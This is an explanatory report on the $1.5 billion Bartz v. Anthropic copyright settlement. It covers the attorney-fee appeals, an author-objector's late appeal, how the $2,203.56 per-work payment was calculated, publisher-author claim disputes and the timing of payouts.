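Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, which call themselves Publishers' Coordination Counsel, appealed together, and Cowan DeBaets appealed separately. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) described both appeals as challenging only the part of the judgment about fees.

The publishers' firms left a little doubt about this. They said they intended to focus on the fee order, but *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* (Cader, 2026) pointed out that their notice of appeal covers the whole July 20 judgment and the earlier orders behind it. If they attacked the settlement itself, their appeal would no longer be "solely" about fees, and the Effective Date would move. *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, concluded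 that the appeal would not affect payments. That reading is more sensible, because lawyers often word these notices broadly to avoid losing an issue, and firms that want a share of the fund have no reason to destroy the settlement that created it.

Cowan DeBaets filed a narrower appeal that "does not seek to alter the total amount of attorneys' fees awarded," according to Writer Beware, so it apparently wants part of class counsel's $101.6 million. Class members would lose nothing if it won.

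The reported parts of the notice from the publishers' firms include no such promise, so the class could lose some money if those firms win. Class counsel once requested $75 million for all three firms, and these two would have received only part of it. Class counsel told the judge that Anthropic's final $450 million payment would more than cover any reserve the appeals required. The appeals therefore put at risk, at most, the second installment of each author's money.

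### Did a class member appeal?

Stacy Werner, the lawyer and author who had spoken at the May hearing, mailed a notice of appeal postmarked August 25. Class counsel named her in a report on September 2. Writer Beware reported the same day that a class member, whom it did not name, had filed a notice of appeal on August 31. This was almost certainly Werner's notice, since the dates fit and class counsel mentioned no other objector.

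Werner called the document an "Objector's Request to Appeal/Intervene in Appeal." According to Writer Beware, she objected to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees. Martínez-Olguín had given reasons for her decision on all three, so it would have been hard to show a clear abuse of discretion on any of them.

According to a notice on the docket, the filing was not in the proper form and Werner had to resubmit it. Writer Beware, relying on the novelist Courtney Milan, said the filing was apparently not too late. Class counsel argued that it was not a notice of appeal and that any notice she filed now would be late.

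Class counsel's argument about time is much stronger than their argument about form. The federal appellate rules don't allow a court to dismiss an appeal over an informal title. But a notice of appeal has to reach the court within 30 days of the judgment, and Werner mailed hers on the 36th day. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the Supreme Court held that judges have no power to excuse a missed deadline in a civil appeal, even for a sympathetic reason, and a docket notice about form doesn't extend the deadline.

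Her only way around the deadline was to ask Martínez-Olguín for an extension by September 18 and show excusable neglect or good cause. There is no public report that she did, or that Martínez-Olguín or the Ninth Circuit has ruled on her request.

If a court had accepted the appeal, the Effective Date would have been in doubt, and Milan speculated that payments could be delayed substantially. But PayAuthors reported that on September 15 Martínez-Olguín approved an update to the settlement website that gave November 15 as the target for the first payments. The approval suggests that the judge did not see Werner's request as an obstacle, though it was not a ruling on that request.

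### Where does $2,203.56 come from?

Anthropic had paid three of its four installments, or 70% of the $1.5 billion, by August 19. Class counsel expected the fund to hold about $1.083 billion, including interest, by mid-November. From that, they subtracted a matching 70% of their fee and all the other costs the judge had approved.

The first column below is class counsel's calculation. The second applies the same method to Anthropic's last payment, leaving out interest on it.

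| Item | First payment | Second payment |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | $1,083,000,000 | $450,000,000 |
| Class counsel's fee | −$71,092,778 | −$30,468,333 |
| Past expenses | −$2,635,197 | None |
| Reserve for future costs | −$18,220,000 | None |
| Awards to the class representatives | −$45,000 | None |
| **Left for class members** | **$991,007,025** | **$419,531,667** |
| **Per work, for 449,731 claimed works** | **$2,203.56** | **about $933** |

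The total of about $3,136 is slightly more than Milan's July estimate of $3,127. Class members had claimed 9,241 more works since the April count she used, which lowered the payment by about $64, but interest added about $73. The final claims rate was 93.2%.

Class counsel also planned to collect their fee, minus the 10% the judge had held back, when the class received its first payments. So the difference between the agreement and what Alsup thought counsel had promised has not mattered in practice so far.

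### Who claimed what?

In early September, JND sent every claimant a summary of all the claims on each of their books. Claimants had 30 days, later extended to 60, to settle any differences. Many authors learned from the summary that someone else was claiming their money.

Writer Beware heard mostly about two kinds of mistake. Some publishers had claimed half or all of the payment for books whose rights had reverted to the author, including 16 books by one writer. Others had claimed the whole payment for books still in print, for which the default share is half. Kensington's chief executive blamed a misunderstanding about the bulk claim form, and other publishers told JND they had meant to choose the default. JND began correcting those claims itself. Several HarperCollins authors said the publisher had withdrawn claims on reverted books by September 8.

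So many publishers made the same error that a confusing form is a more likely cause than greed. But when a publisher mistakenly claimed 100%, its form left nothing for authors who had not filed their own claims.

Reverted rights also caused disagreements. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) gave August 10, 2022, the settlement's download date, as the general cutoff for an author to keep the full payment. Writer Beware complained that authors should have been told this before they filed their claims.

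Some summaries also listed literary agents, with claims of 15% to 25%. Several agencies said they had never filed a claim, and one agent suspected that publishers had copied the agency's name from the payment clause in the author's contract. The Guild said that any agent who is owed a commission has to get it from the author.

The largest gaps concerned textbooks. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association (TAA) told the judge in a letter that some publishers wanted 85% to 95% of the payment, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026). The Guild explained that many educational publishers apply the royalty rate when a contract doesn't mention money from lawsuits. An author with a 10% royalty would get about $220 of the first payment, compared with $1,102 under an even split.

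The publishers have some basis for splitting the settlement money by royalty rate, because many textbook authors transferred the whole copyright and kept only a right to royalties. But that rate divides income from selling a book that the publisher paid to produce and distribute, and the settlement money involves no such costs. Macmillan has since lowered its claims on educational works to 50%, according to TAA's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps* (2026), so at least one publisher did not think the royalty rate had to determine the split.

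### Why did agreed books appear as disputed?

Even when owners agreed on their shares, the website could still list their books as disputed. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, described seven of her own books listed this way, although she and her publisher had entered the same shares. She wrote to JND on October 1 and said she might go to the court if she got no answer. JND's chief executive replied three days later with the details she had asked for. Several of the books had moved to the agreed list, but the website still showed most of them as disputed.

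Writer Beware reported in November, citing the newsletter *Publishers Lunch*, that JND was reviewing every correction by hand. Nobody had told claimants this at the start, so authors who still saw the old figures kept entering the same corrections. The delay mattered because JND removed any book updated after November 2 from the first round of payments, so an author who fixed a publisher's mistake after that date would have to wait for a later round.

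In a letter the court received in late October, TAA said that about three dozen claimants had asked it for help. Some had missed the first email, and others had lost their changes or could not find out whom to contact at their publisher. TAA asked the judge to make sure that no author lost a claim over a technical mistake. She had not ruled on the letter when PayAuthors reported it.

These complaints can't show what share of claims went wrong, because they come from people who had problems and class counsel did not say in their September report how many books were in dispute. Still, the same errors affected authors at dozens of publishers, and the objectors had reason to worry about publishers' advantages in this process. A large publisher could fix thousands of claims with one message to JND, while an author had to notice and correct each mistake.

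### Has the money gone out?

On October 23, class counsel and Anthropic told the judge that they now expected to make the first payments in the week of November 23, PayAuthors reported. JND sent notices on November 13 listing the books it was about to pay for, and owners had until November 20 to dispute a listed payment. Powers complained that the notice emphasized disputes so much that authors might think they had to do something to get paid. Authors who agreed with the shares didn't have to do anything.

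On November 23 the Authors Guild wrote that undisputed claims would be paid that week, at $2,203.56 per work. The settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, still described the payments as expected on November 27. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, on the technology site Paktechstan, that money had begun to reach authors. The amount and schedule are well documented, but there is less evidence that authors have received money, because neither the Guild nor the settlement website had confirmed it in those updates.

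The second payment should come much sooner than class members expected. The Guild reported that Anthropic's stock market listing, in the week before November 23, started a 30-day deadline for the company to pay its last $450 million. The money is therefore due by about December 20, 2026, nine months ahead of the original date.

Owners who still disagree about a book will have to wait longer. TAA told its members on November 18 that JND would take up disputed claims after Thanksgiving, and that the Special Master's procedure was not yet final. It also warned that a dispute would go to the Special Master only if a claimant asked, whereas the Guild had written that unresolved disputes would eventually go to him. An author who relied on the Guild's statement could wait for a decision without knowing that a claimant had to request it.
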